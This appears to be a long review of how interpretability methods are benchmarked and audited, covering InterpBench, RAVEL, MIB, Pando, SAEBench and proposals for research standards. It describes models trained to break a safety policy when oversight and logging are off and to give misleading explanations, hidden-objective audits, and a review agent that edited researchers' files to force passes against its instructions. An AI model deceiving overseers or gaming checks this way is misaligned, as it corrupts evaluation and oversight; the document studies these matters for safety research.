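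A proof also needs an exact definition of the right answer for every input, which exists for permutations but not for "a helpful reply". Researchers could instead try to prove something narrower about a language model, such as that it always closes its brackets, but this would test only the part of an explanation about brackets.

Description length doesn't require a proof or a definition of the right answer, so it should be easier to apply to large models. Parameter decomposition, which has already worked on a small language model, uses a similar preference for few and simple pieces to search for one explanation. But using description length to judge between two finished explanations would require their proponents to agree on how to count the bits, including the bits for whatever each explanation leaves out.

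For larger models, researchers can still look for experiments where the rival explanations predict different results, as Stander and colleagues did with the absolute value. Their result counted against the matrix account as originally stated, but it didn't show that the coset account was complete.

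## What do the shared benchmarks test, and how do methods score?

Researchers took three papers to work out how one kind of small network combines permutations. Benchmarks are a quicker way to compare methods. Some benchmarks test whether a method recovers a mechanism that a network actually uses. Others test whether it helps with a task such as steering a model, where a prompt or a simple classifier might work just as well.

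### Networks with a built-in circuit

Checking whether a method finds the right circuit is easier when the circuit is known in advance. Tracr turns a short program into a transformer that carries it out, but the result looks little like a trained network because most of its weights are zero and none of its features overlap. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead provides 86 small transformers trained to follow known programs. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit for picking the right name.

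Gupta and colleagues first assigned each step of a program to a part of the network. During training, they swapped that part's activations between two inputs, made the matching swap in the program, and adjusted the weights until the network and the program gave the same output. An earlier version of this training stopped there, so a network meant to compute 3x + 2 could pass even if components with no assigned step also influenced its answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore swapped activations in those components too, and penalised any change in the output.

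They then compared five methods on 16 of the models. Each method ranks the network's connections by how likely they are to belong to the circuit. Its score is the chance that a randomly chosen connection from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

ACDC, which removes connections and checks how the output changes, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which parts to keep. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits people had found by hand, found no clear winner between the two. Edge attribution patching did poorly, but a slower variant that combines several gradient calculations did about as well as ACDC.

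The built-in circuits may not include every component that affects these models' output. Gupta and colleagues found that only components in the circuit affected the output when they replaced activations with averages, but some components outside it also did when they used zeros. They note that researchers widely consider zeros unreliable for this purpose.

### Separating what a model knows about a city

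*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity in a model without changing the others. For example, a researcher tries to make the model place Paris in Japan without also changing the language it gives for Paris. The prompts cover cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The data includes 3,552 cities, each with six attributes such as country, language and time zone. Researchers fit a method on one part of the data, then score it on entities or wordings not in that part.

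These scores for Llama 2, with seven billion parameters, average a method's success at changing the intended attribute and at preserving the others:

| Method | Information used to build the features | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all the activations | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | Activations only | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations only | 48.6 | 46.8 |
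| Adversarial probe | Attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected single dimensions | Desired results of swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Trained directions | Desired results of swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Trained directions, several attributes at once | Desired results of swaps, including what should stay the same | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An intervention that did nothing would score about 50, because it would never change the intended attribute and would always preserve the others. The sparse autoencoder's 48.6 therefore means that, on average, it changed a slightly larger share of the answers it should have preserved than of the answers it was meant to change.

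The best method was also trained on the quantity that the benchmark measures. It still had to generalise to new cities and wordings, so it wasn't just memorising answers. But the autoencoder receives no such training, so the best method's lead over it is weak evidence of which would be better at finding something that nobody had specified.

None of the five supervised methods could cleanly separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. The methods had different training objectives but failed on the same pairs, perhaps because Llama 2 stores the attributes in each pair together.

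### One benchmark for circuits and variables

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) covers a wider range of methods and uses ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to a Llama model with eight billion parameters. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) chose arithmetic and picking the right name because researchers had studied these tasks heavily, and two kinds of multiple-choice question because researchers had studied them less. They also included part of RAVEL. They fixed the altered version of every prompt in advance, which removes one of the choices that made earlier circuit scores hard to compare. They keep a private test set for the four main tasks, and for the names task it uses names that aren't in the public data.

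In the circuit track, each method proposes circuits of many sizes, starting at 0.1% of the model's connections. Mueller and colleagues give each method two scores. One is higher when the circuits do well on the task, even if they do better than the full model. The other measures the distance between the circuits' preference for the right answer and the model's, so 0 is best. Random circuits had distances of around 0.7. On the names task, the best distance was between 0.01 and 0.03, depending on the model, but on the harder set of school science questions it was 0.18. The variant of edge attribution patching that had done well on InterpBench was the best overall.

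The second track tests whether a method can find where a model holds one step of a calculation. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by first working out whether to carry a one, and a researcher thinks certain activations hold this carry. The researcher replaces those activations with the ones from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the researcher is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

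The table gives three of the results, averaged over layers:

| Method | Position of the right option (Gemma) | Carried one (Llama) | Country of a city (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained directions | 77 | 54 | 57 |
| Selected single dimensions | 63 | 47 | 53 |
| Principal components | 52 | 37 | 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 51 | 38 | 49 |
| Replace all the activations | 44 | 35 | 49 |

In each column, choosing among the raw dimensions of the activations scored higher than choosing among autoencoder features. Mueller and colleagues found this to be generally true and concluded that autoencoder features were no better than raw dimensions as a unit of analysis.

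The methods scored low on finding the carried one, and every method was at chance with Gemma, which reads numbers one digit at a time. The methods may have failed to find the carry, or the models may do addition some other way. Nobody knows which, because Mueller and colleagues had to guess the procedure before they could test for it. A low score on an ordinary model can therefore be evidence against the guessed procedure as much as against the method.

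Few groups have competed on MIB so far. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report no clear winner in an open competition that attracted four teams with ten methods. Only one team entered the second track. One team combined several existing methods and got a task-performance score of 2.43 on GPT-2's name circuit, compared with 1.85 for the best overall baseline and 2.30 for a slow method that tests connections one by one. Another team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign from one sample to the next. This gave very small distances on the names task, but on one set of multiple-choice questions it gave a distance of 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain edge attribution patching.

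In the second track, the only team raised the score for a city's country in Llama from 58 to 70 by adding nonlinear steps while training the directions. One objection is that a flexible enough map can find variables that the model doesn't have. A simpler, much less flexible version also scored 70, which makes that explanation of the gain less likely here, but Arad and colleagues still want further controls.

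### One item from Pando

A researcher could recover a mechanism without any interpretability tool if the model's own explanation described it accurately. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed the *Pando* benchmark to control for this. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to follow hidden decision rules and varied whether the models gave accurate explanations of those rules.

In one scenario, the model decides whether to break a safety policy. Each input lists ten facts, such as how long the conversation has lasted, whether the user is authorised and whether anyone is logging the session. A typical item goes through these steps:

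1. Zhong and colleagues choose a rule that depends on three of the ten facts. One branch of it might be "yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk estimate is above 70".
2. They train the model on 100,000 examples and keep it only if it follows the rule more than 95% of the time.
3. They give it an input with low oversight, no logging and a risk of 90. It answers "yes".
4. If someone asks why, an honest model names those three facts. A misleading one cites three others, such as the user's low trust score. A third kind has had no training in explaining itself.
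5. An AI agent sees the model's answers to ten such inputs, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool. From these, GPT-5.1 writes down what it thinks the rule is.
6. GPT-4.1 applies the guessed rule to 90 other inputs. If it predicts the model's answer on 72 of them, the accuracy is 80%.

A second score leaves out thresholds and measures only how well the guessed facts match the real ones. If the agent guessed oversight, logging and tool access, two of its three guesses would be right and it would have found two of the three real facts, for a score of 0.67.

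The percentages below are average accuracies over rules that depend on one to four facts:

| What the agent receives besides the ten answers | No explanation training | Honest models | Misleading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
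| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models were honest, asking them worked best. Otherwise the best tool was relevance patching, which works backwards from the answer to estimate how much each fact contributed. It helped much more with finding the right facts than with predicting answers. On models without explanation training, it raised the score for naming facts from 61.6% to 78.4%. To predict answers, the agent also has to work out the thresholds and how the conditions combine. With four facts in the rule, every method's accuracy was between about 57% and 61%.

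Zhong and colleagues also looked at why the other tools failed. For each tool, they measured how much of the variation in its scores came from whether a fact was part of the rule. The share was about 56% for relevance patching and about 2% for the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words. Another 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores came from which fact was being scored. The logit lens was mostly detecting that the input mentioned oversight, for example, whether or not the model was using it.

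A program with no access to the model's internals scored 78.5% on the misleading models, almost the same as relevance patching. It listed decision trees that fitted the ten answers and combined their predictions by vote. The program relied on the fact that the rule was a decision tree, an advantage that an investigator of an ordinary model wouldn't have. Still, its score suggests that much of the best tool's gain could also have come from a good guess about the kind of rule.

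Zhong and colleagues then had a coding agent, Claude Code, spend about 25 hours trying to improve on these results. It ran 78 experiments and gained one or two points of accuracy over relevance patching, mostly within the margin of error.

### Known answers for input attribution

Researchers in explainable AI, who mostly study which inputs mattered to a prediction, have also begun to build tests with known answers. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that counted more than 400 metrics for explanations. Several studies have found many such metrics unreliable.

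An earlier benchmark used artificial pictures of birds, whose wings or beaks a researcher can remove cleanly. A part's true importance is how much the model's output changes when the part is removed. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the idea to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations in nine widely used methods. The right answer depends on what the model does, so a method scores well if it identifies an irrelevant feature that the model relies on. But these tests cover only how the output depends on the inputs, so two networks that react identically to every removal would have the same right answer even if they computed their outputs differently.

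### Benchmarks for usefulness

SAEBench is the standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders. Some of its eight metrics are close to practical tasks. One tests whether suppressing features linked to dangerous biology makes the model lose that knowledge while keeping the rest. Another uses a classifier trained on biased data, such as a set in which all the doctors are men. It tests whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions after the autoencoder features most closely tied to gender are removed.

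Karvonen and colleagues evaluated over 200 autoencoders of seven types. Autoencoders with better reconstruction did not reliably score better on the other metrics. "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which learn a nested series of dictionaries, were slightly worse at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight metrics at typical levels of sparsity. Their advantage grew with dictionary size. Simpler methods beat autoencoders on several tasks, but Karvonen and colleagues kept those tasks to cover a range of uses.

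Chanin (2026), a co-author of SAEBench, audited six of its evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, including one added after SAEBench was published. Chanin first ran each evaluation five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. A score based on 113 classification datasets hardly changed, so a difference of 0.01 between two autoencoders would be meaningful. Targeted probe perturbation, which measures whether removing the features for one profession harms only that profession's classifier, was much noisier. With 50 features removed, its average score was 0.094, but two autoencoders would have to differ by 0.083 before anyone could be confident that the difference was real.

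With 500 features removed, scores on this metric and the one for removing gender bias both fell as training went on, as if training made the autoencoder worse. Both are among the five metrics on which Matryoshka autoencoders had done best, so the case for these autoencoders is somewhat weaker than it first appeared. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the two metrics.

Even the better metrics couldn't distinguish similar autoencoders very well. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each. On several metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed, so a researcher who trained each variant only once would have picked the best one mostly by luck.

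Autoencoders have done poorly in comparisons with simpler tools. AxBench (2025) compares ways of steering language models. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, it showed that prompting and finetuning often work better than interpretability methods. Chanin writes that autoencoders also did worse than a simple method that uses the difference between the average activations on texts with and without a concept.

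The results for detecting concepts are similar. Chanin cites a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in which ordinary linear probes beat probes built on autoencoder features when data were scarce, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. One might expect a dictionary of general features to help in these conditions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results the same year on a safety-related task, and made autoencoders a lower priority.

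Linear probes and prompts have an advantage in these comparisons because somebody has already decided which concept to look for. A probe for harmful requests, for example, needs examples of harmful requests. The comparisons are strong evidence against using autoencoders where such examples exist, but they don't test whether autoencoders can find concepts that nobody thought to label.

Audits for hidden objectives come closer to that use. In these audits, auditors try to discover a goal that researchers trained into a model. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known audit in 2025, and AuditBench (2026) compares auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours. But auditors can also succeed by questioning the model cleverly or searching training documents, so it can be hard to tell how much the interpretability tools helped.

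Zhong and colleagues put a limit on that contribution. Suppose an auditor already has the model's answers to some questions and whatever explanation it gives. The most that a tool's output could add to the auditor's accuracy in predicting the model is

gain ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds to what the auditor already knows about the model's next answer. If I is 0.02, the gain can't exceed √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the model's explanation already covers everything relevant, I and the gain are both zero, however accurately the tool describes the model's internals.

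### Do scores for recovery and usefulness go together?

The most direct evidence comes from artificial data. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on activations made from 16,384 known features, then compared each autoencoder's benchmark scores with how closely its dictionary matched those features. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures ranked the autoencoders in the same order.

| Metric | Features used or removed | Correlation with the true match |
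|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept with a few features | 16 | +0.82 |
| Harming only the intended classifier | 10 | −0.03 |
| Harming only the intended classifier | 500 | +0.60 |
| Removing a bias | 10 | +0.65 |
| Removing a bias | 500 | −0.64 |

A better score at detecting concepts was a good sign that an autoencoder had found the right features. The other two metrics depended heavily on a setting that researchers might choose without much thought. Even with ten features removed, a perfect dictionary scored lower on the bias test than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

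Concept detection, though, could help a researcher reject bad autoencoders but would be of little help in choosing among good ones. For single features, nearly every autoencoder was over 99% accurate with 16 features, even though their dictionaries varied a lot in how well they matched the true one.

On real models, the two kinds of benchmark agree about sparse autoencoders, which do badly in RAVEL, MIB and Pando and also lose to simpler methods at steering and detection. This is partly because most of the best-scoring methods train on examples of what the test measures. The agreement doesn't extend to prompting, which is among the best ways to steer a model in AxBench but couldn't enter MIB's circuit track because a prompt doesn't identify any components.

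Gradient-based methods have done fairly well at finding circuits in MIB and at predicting decisions in Pando. Both tests score methods on finding what affects a model's answer, without requiring them to describe how the model's parts work together. Circuit tracing does try to describe this, but it gave no reliable benefit in Pando.

### Are planted mechanisms a fair test?

A network trained to contain a particular circuit may be organised differently from one that learned a task in the usual way. Each InterpBench model also carries out only one algorithm, while a language model does many things at once. Gupta and colleagues give some evidence that the InterpBench models are realistic. The models' weights have a similar distribution to those of normally trained networks, and the models respond to ablation more like those networks than Tracr models do. But the researchers accept that results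 might not carry over to large models.

They reply that InterpBench is a "worst-case analysis", because a method that can't find the circuit in a small, simple model won't find one in a large, complicated model either. Zhong and colleagues make a similar argument for Pando, which they treat as a lower bound on the difficulty of a real audit.

This argument works only if the planted mechanism is easier to find in every way that matters. Edge attribution patching depends on gradients, and it may have failed on InterpBench because the special training left the models with very small ones. It does well on ordinary models in MIB, with a distance of 0.03 on GPT-2's name task compared with 0.75 for random circuits, so rejecting it because of InterpBench would have been a mistake.

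Something similar could have happened to the autoencoders in Pando. Google DeepMind trained them before Zhong and colleagues added the hidden rules to the models, so the autoencoders may have had no features for what the models learned later. The result is still relevant to an auditor who has only an old autoencoder, but it might understate how well autoencoders work in general.

MIB allows a more direct check, because one of its models has a known, planted circuit. Testing each connection separately scored 0.28 on that model, worse than the 0.44 for random guesses, but had one of the best results on GPT-2's name task. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they used too few examples because the method is so slow. An older form of edge attribution patching, which replaces activations with averages, was second best on the planted circuit, at 0.78, but much worse than its rivals on GPT-2. The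 scoring on GPT-2 favours circuits found by swapping activations between prompts, so the difference between planted and learned circuits doesn't fully explain these results. The variant with several gradient steps did well on both models.

### Can a method win without explaining anything?

The opposite complaint about practical benchmarks is that they can reward methods that reveal nothing about the model. A company that only wants a more polite chatbot has no reason to care about this, but if researchers adopted its standard, they would all work on prompts instead of trying to understand models.

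*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* argues that practical tests are nevertheless good for the science, because they give evidence that a finding reflects how the model behaves rather than an artefact of the analysis. This evidence is most convincing when the finding leads to a prediction that a simpler method wouldn't have made. If a researcher finds a "politeness feature" and steers with it, but a prompt works better, the successful steering is weak evidence that the researcher described the feature correctly.

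Pando's design is a reasonable answer to both complaints. A tool gets credit only if it improves on what the same agent could learn from the same ten answers, and the planted rule lets researchers check whether the tool found the right facts. The doubts about planted rules apply to Pando too. Zhong and colleagues also concede that a tool's score depends partly on how well GPT-5.1 can use its output, so a correct explanation in an awkward format could still score badly.

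## How could common standards be built, and is it too early for them?

Benchmarks such as Pando compare methods, but they don't check the claims in individual papers. In 2026 four groups proposed ways to do that. Lan and colleagues want public reviewing to continue after a paper appears. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, in *The Story is Not the Science*, had an AI agent review studies, partly by running their code. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* sets out three requirements for a claim, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* proposes judging research by the decisions it enables.

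Suppose a researcher says that a certain direction is a language model's "Texas feature". Each proposal would require something different.

| Proposal | What the researcher would have to add |
|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | A public page linking the claim to its evidence and assumptions, where others can post objections |
| Bai and colleagues | The plan, code and data, in a form that a reviewer can run |
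| *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* | A test that could refute the claim, results from repeated runs, and a prediction about new inputs |
| *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* | A decision that the feature improves, and a comparison with simpler methods |

Fazl Barez co-wrote all of these except the one by Bai and colleagues, and also co-wrote the five-dimension framework for measuring explanations. The similarities between them are therefore weak evidence that the field agrees.

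### Reviewing after publication

Researchers already correct each other's work, but often where few people will look. Lan and colleagues mention a forum comment in which someone used a different test on the GPT-2 circuit for picking the right name. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original effect, and the commenter wasn't sure how to interpret the numbers. Someone who read only the paper wouldn't know about this result.

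Lan and colleagues propose a platform to supplement peer review, where anyone could post a failed replication, a missing control or a question about a single graph, and others could continue the work. Claims would also come with maps of what they depend on. For example, "the Texas feature makes the model answer Austin" might depend on an ablation, which depends on the assumption that the reference value was neutral. If someone showed that this assumption was false, the software would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it. Researchers who disagreed about what a claim depends on could keep separate maps.

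Lessons that kept recurring would become guidelines. Researchers would debate these on the platform, and professional auditors could use them. Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to be minimal and open to revision. They also say nobody should trust the system until people have tried it in practice.

They illustrate an audit with an invented study. Doctors use a model to judge whether a patient's description suggests a heart attack, and researchers claim to have found the responsible components by activation patching. The auditors repeat the experiment with new seeds and get similar results. Then they notice that the study measured only the probability of the answer "urgent", which can rise even as the model moves towards the opposite answer. Some made-up numbers show how:

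| | Before patching | After patching |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "urgent" | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Probability of "not urgent" | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Difference between their logarithms | 0 | −0.29 |

Probability moved from irrelevant words to both answers, but more of it went to "not urgent". When the auditors recalculated the results using the difference between the two answers, several components that had looked important had little effect or a negative one, so the auditors rejected the study's main claim.

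This is a good argument for audits, and also a reason guidelines have to be open to revision. The difference covers only two answers, so a rule that always required it would be wrong for a study in which a third answer mattered.

Lan and colleagues cite precedents from other fields. MIAME, published in 2001, lists the minimum that biologists should report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. Medical researchers use GRADE to rate how certain a body of evidence is, and programmers use High Integrity C++ to write reliable software for cars and aircraft. MIAME seems the best model for a young field, because biologists can agree on what to report before they agree on what counts as a good result. GRADE requires more agreement, since researchers must decide which outcomes matter before they can rate the evidence for a treatment.

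The main obstacle is getting researchers to participate. The platform has no users yet, and checking someone else's graph does little for a researcher's career. Lan and colleagues hope that public portfolios of reviews, similar to programmers' profiles on GitHub, will help, but that depends on whether employers value them.

### Running the code

Submissions to NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025, and reviewers often have no time to run a paper's code. Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, a system based on Anthropic's Claude Code, to do this. They tested it on 30 pieces of interpretability research. AI agents had produced 20, half by replicating known results and half by investigating open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other 10 were published projects by human researchers.

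The system works through a yes-or-no checklist with three parts:

- **Coherence:** Do the results support the conclusions, and does the code follow the plan?
- **Reproducibility:** Does the code run, and does a fresh session that hasn't seen the report get the same results to within 5%?
- **Generalisability:** Does the finding hold for at least one example with a new model and one with new data?

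Three human experts used the same checklist, with one expert assigned to each project. They found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 that the experts had missed.

Most of the 51 problems that only the system found concerned reproducibility or generalisability. Bai and colleagues report that only the system found 55.3% of the reproducibility problems, 57.1% of the generalisability problems and 22.6% of the coherence problems. This breakdown is only a rough guide, because the per-project averages in their appendix would add up to about 137 such problems instead of 51.

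One of the agent-written studies examined how a model completes acronyms. It reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit without mentioning that it had tested only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent used the whole dataset and got 0.72. The human expert had found nothing wrong. In another study, ablating the supposed circuit for recognising unanswerable questions had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. The expert had noted only that the justification was insufficient.

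The experts also found 20 problems that the system missed. For instance, one report listed a neuron's effect on a whole multilingual task as +0.13, but the figure came from translation alone.

The comparison somewhat favours the system, which reviewed each project three times, while each expert reviewed a project once. Bai and colleagues counted a failure if it appeared in any of the system's three runs. Some of the disagreements were also about what the checklist meant. For example, the system treated repeated blocks of code as redundant, and the experts mostly didn't.

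A second experiment gives better evidence that running the code helps. When the system could only read the report, or could read the code but not run it, the system's agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to about 45% on average. It is also faster than an expert, taking about an hour for a human-written project compared with 3.35 hours. But it needs supervision, because in early runs it sometimes edited the researchers' files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this.

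### Requirements for claims

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* calls a claim falsifiable if a specific test could show it is wrong, reproducible if researchers get the same finding on repeated runs and on different inputs, and predictive if it implies what will happen in untested cases.

The paper's main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and must choose a gender for the doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine "el". Suppose that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. The neuron might represent "doctor", which would suggest that the model is biased, or it might represent "man". Both readings fit all the data, but they lead to different predictions about a sentence describing a male nurse. A researcher who has to make a prediction would need to look for such a case.

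No family of methods in the paper meets all three requirements. The only clear passes are concept bottleneck models for falsifiability and probes for reproducibility. These ratings are hard to use because the requirements apply to claims, and one method can support many claims. For example, a probe can easily test the claim "the state can be read from these activations", but "the model is thinking about Texas" is hard to test with any method. The requirements would work better for judging papers than methods.

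### Judging research by decisions

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* calls research actionable if it leads someone to make a decision outside interpretability that they wouldn't otherwise have made. It rates actionability on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify the action, and validation is how good the evidence is that the action works. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" rates low on both. Model editing, in which researchers change particular weights to correct a fact and then measure the result, rates high on both.

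The paper ends with a checklist for researchers:

1. Define the problem that the work should eventually help to solve.
2. Identify who would use the result, such as developers or doctors.
3. Say what those people should do differently.
4. Try it, if possible, and measure the effect.
5. Use large models and realistic data.
6. Check that the method beats simple alternatives such as prompting, works in other settings, leaves other abilities intact and gives its audience useful explanations.

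According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, researchers have little incentive to do this, because conferences accept a paper for a new method alone and reviewers may dismiss applications as "merely engineering". It cites a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. It also cites an earlier study, which found that most citations of interpretability papers don't credit them with any change to training, architecture or evaluation.

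The workshop figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, and people who submit to a workshop on practical uses are probably not typical. The citation study is better evidence that interpretability has had limited practical influence. Neither shows that incentives are the reason, since the methods may not have been good enough.

### The case for waiting

Olah and Jermyn point out that sciences usually begin with qualitative discoveries. Biologists had to discover cells before anyone could count white blood cells. Mature fields can rely on standard measures because earlier researchers worked out what was worth measuring. Interpretability researchers still disagree about whether features are the right thing to study, so a measure they adopt now is partly a guess about what is worth measuring.

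Any single number also discards most of the data. The four datasets in Anscombe's quartet have nearly identical means, standard deviations and correlations, but their graphs look completely different. Olah and Jermyn criticize papers that define a metric, claim that it corresponds to some property, and then measure it very carefully. They call this "cargo-cult science", Richard Feynman's term for work that imitates the outward form of science. Error bars don't help if the metric doesn't track the property. Standards could encourage such papers, because results in a familiar format are easy to defend.

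Some important discoveries needed no statistics. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope, the pattern was too complex and regular to be noise or a flaw in the lens. Olah and Jermyn call this the "signal of structure". They think Hooke's observation would be convincing even if he had first looked at hundreds of uninteresting things and not reported them. Bai and colleagues use a checklist that includes an item on error bars and statistical tests, and Hooke's drawings would probably have failed it.

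An interpretability leaderboard could also do harm if people trusted it as much as they trust benchmarks of a model's abilities. In mainstream machine learning, researchers can work quickly with weak statistics because a public benchmark soon shows whether an idea works. Interpretability researchers who work this way lack that safeguard, because no benchmark tests whether they have understood a network's internals. Planted circuits may be unrealistic, and nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary network.

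Practical tests may have their own drawback. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (yogesh, 2026) distinguishes two "scoreboards", one for whether researchers learned something about the model and one for whether they improved a practical metric. Researchers can in theory keep both, but progress on a metric is easier to see, so the metric ends up deciding which projects continue. Researchers who study a model's internals then have to compete with people who skip that work, and a project that taught them a lot could end because a prompt scored better on the metric.

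yogesh's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into readable text. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can tell which part of an activation produced an explanation, and that the text may describe things the activation doesn't contain. This is a serious limitation, but it doesn't show that a metric displaced understanding. To show that, yogesh would need an example of a project that was producing real insight and ended because a simpler method outperformed it.

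In response to Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic work, *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) argues that nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to practical insights. One good example is the discovery of "induction heads", attention heads that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Researchers found them while trying to understand transformers, and according to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, the finding later influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. A reviewer who required a practical use at the time might have rejected the work.

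### What happened with sparse autoencoders

Researchers have already tried organising work around early metrics. In 2024, many worked on improving the reconstruction and sparsity scores of sparse autoencoders. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) presented its design as a "Pareto improvement", meaning the design did better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

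Neel Nanda, who co-wrote that paper, later recalled in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had "pretty mediocre metrics" during this period but tried to improve them because they were numbers. He doesn't think he learned much in the first half of that year.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tested whether autoencoders could help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests, including those with new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data, and a probe using about 20 did well on familiar data but noticeably worse on new data. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

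Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. These probes did significantly worse on the new data too, which suggests that the reconstructions had lost information relevant to the task. The reconstruction error hadn't shown this because it doesn't measure how important the lost information is.

They also found a problem with average interpretability scores, which don't account for how often each feature is active. Suppose nine features are perfectly readable but each is active on only 1% of inputs, while a tenth is unreadable and active on 50%. The average score is 0.9. Weighting each feature by how often it is active gives 0.09/0.59, or about 0.15.

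*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reports similar disappointments. An accompanying post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes how autoencoders repeatedly gave promising results that disappeared once the researchers compared the autoencoders with a strong, simple method. Few earlier studies had made such rigorous comparisons.

All this supports Olah and Jermyn's main point, because researchers had measured the numbers properly without knowing what they meant. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also supports it. In its artificial tests, most designs reconstructed activations fairly well but missed nearly all the true features.

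But another standard, comparison with a simple method, exposed the problem. Looking at the features might not have been enough to reveal it. Smith and colleagues say that autoencoders show far more structure than chance would produce, and other researchers have found readable features even in random networks.

The episode also gives yogesh some support, because Nanda still considers autoencoders "pretty great" for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. Tests that start from a known concept can't measure that ability, so researchers who relied only on them could abandon a good tool for discovery.

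The four proposals would have helped to different degrees. MechEvalAgent would probably have passed many of the papers, since their code could run and their numbers could be correct. A map of claims might have included the assumption that lower error means better features, but somebody would still have had to question it. Requiring reproducibility would have revealed that autoencoders trained with different seeds learn different features. The last item on the actionability checklist, comparison with simple alternatives, would have caught the main problem most directly.

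### Replies to the case for waiting

Lan and colleagues agree that it is too early for finished standards but want to start developing them now. They argue that early drafts would show where researchers disagree, and that the field would be harder to organise once it was larger and more varied. They answer the worry that methods change too quickly by noting that activation patching, steering and circuit discovery have lasted. That answer is reasonable for general advice, such as trying several kinds of altered prompt, but not for detailed rules about a technique that might lose favour within two years, as sparse autoencoders partly did.

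*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* leaves room for exploratory work by treating actionability as one criterion among others. The Google DeepMind team also lets researchers follow their curiosity, but suggests setting a time limit, typically two weeks. Researchers should then look for an objective test of their findings, which can be a prediction about the model. Two weeks is very short for the kind of research Bau defends, though the team accepts that the best period will vary.

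Researchers who want full understanding also use quantitative measures, such as the size and faithfulness of the circuits in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. So both scoreboards yogesh describes could have measures.

Even *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which supports the pragmatic approach, warns that better tasks don't remove the danger altogether. People could keep improving their scores on a practical task without checking what the scores mean, as happened with reconstruction error.

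### Standards that both sides could accept now

The two sides disagree more about which numbers to pursue than about how to report a study. Olah and Jermyn have no objection to quantitative research where it is appropriate, and Lan and colleagues don't want arbitrary pass marks. Both could probably accept these rules:

- **Publish what others need to rerun the study.** This includes the code, data, random seeds and a full list of the examples used. Researchers can do this without agreeing on what a feature is.
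- **Show typical examples as well as the best ones.** A random sample of a feature's activations lets readers look at the raw observations and makes it harder to hide failures.
- **Rule out other sources of the pattern.** Olah and Jermyn ask for this even when a pattern is striking, and a control with random weights is one way to do it.
- **Justify a metric before optimising it.** Researchers should say what property the number is supposed to track and give evidence that it does, for instance from a network whose mechanism is known.
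- **State whether the claim is about understanding or usefulness.** Claims of usefulness need a comparison with a strong simple method. Claims about understanding need a prediction that could fail.

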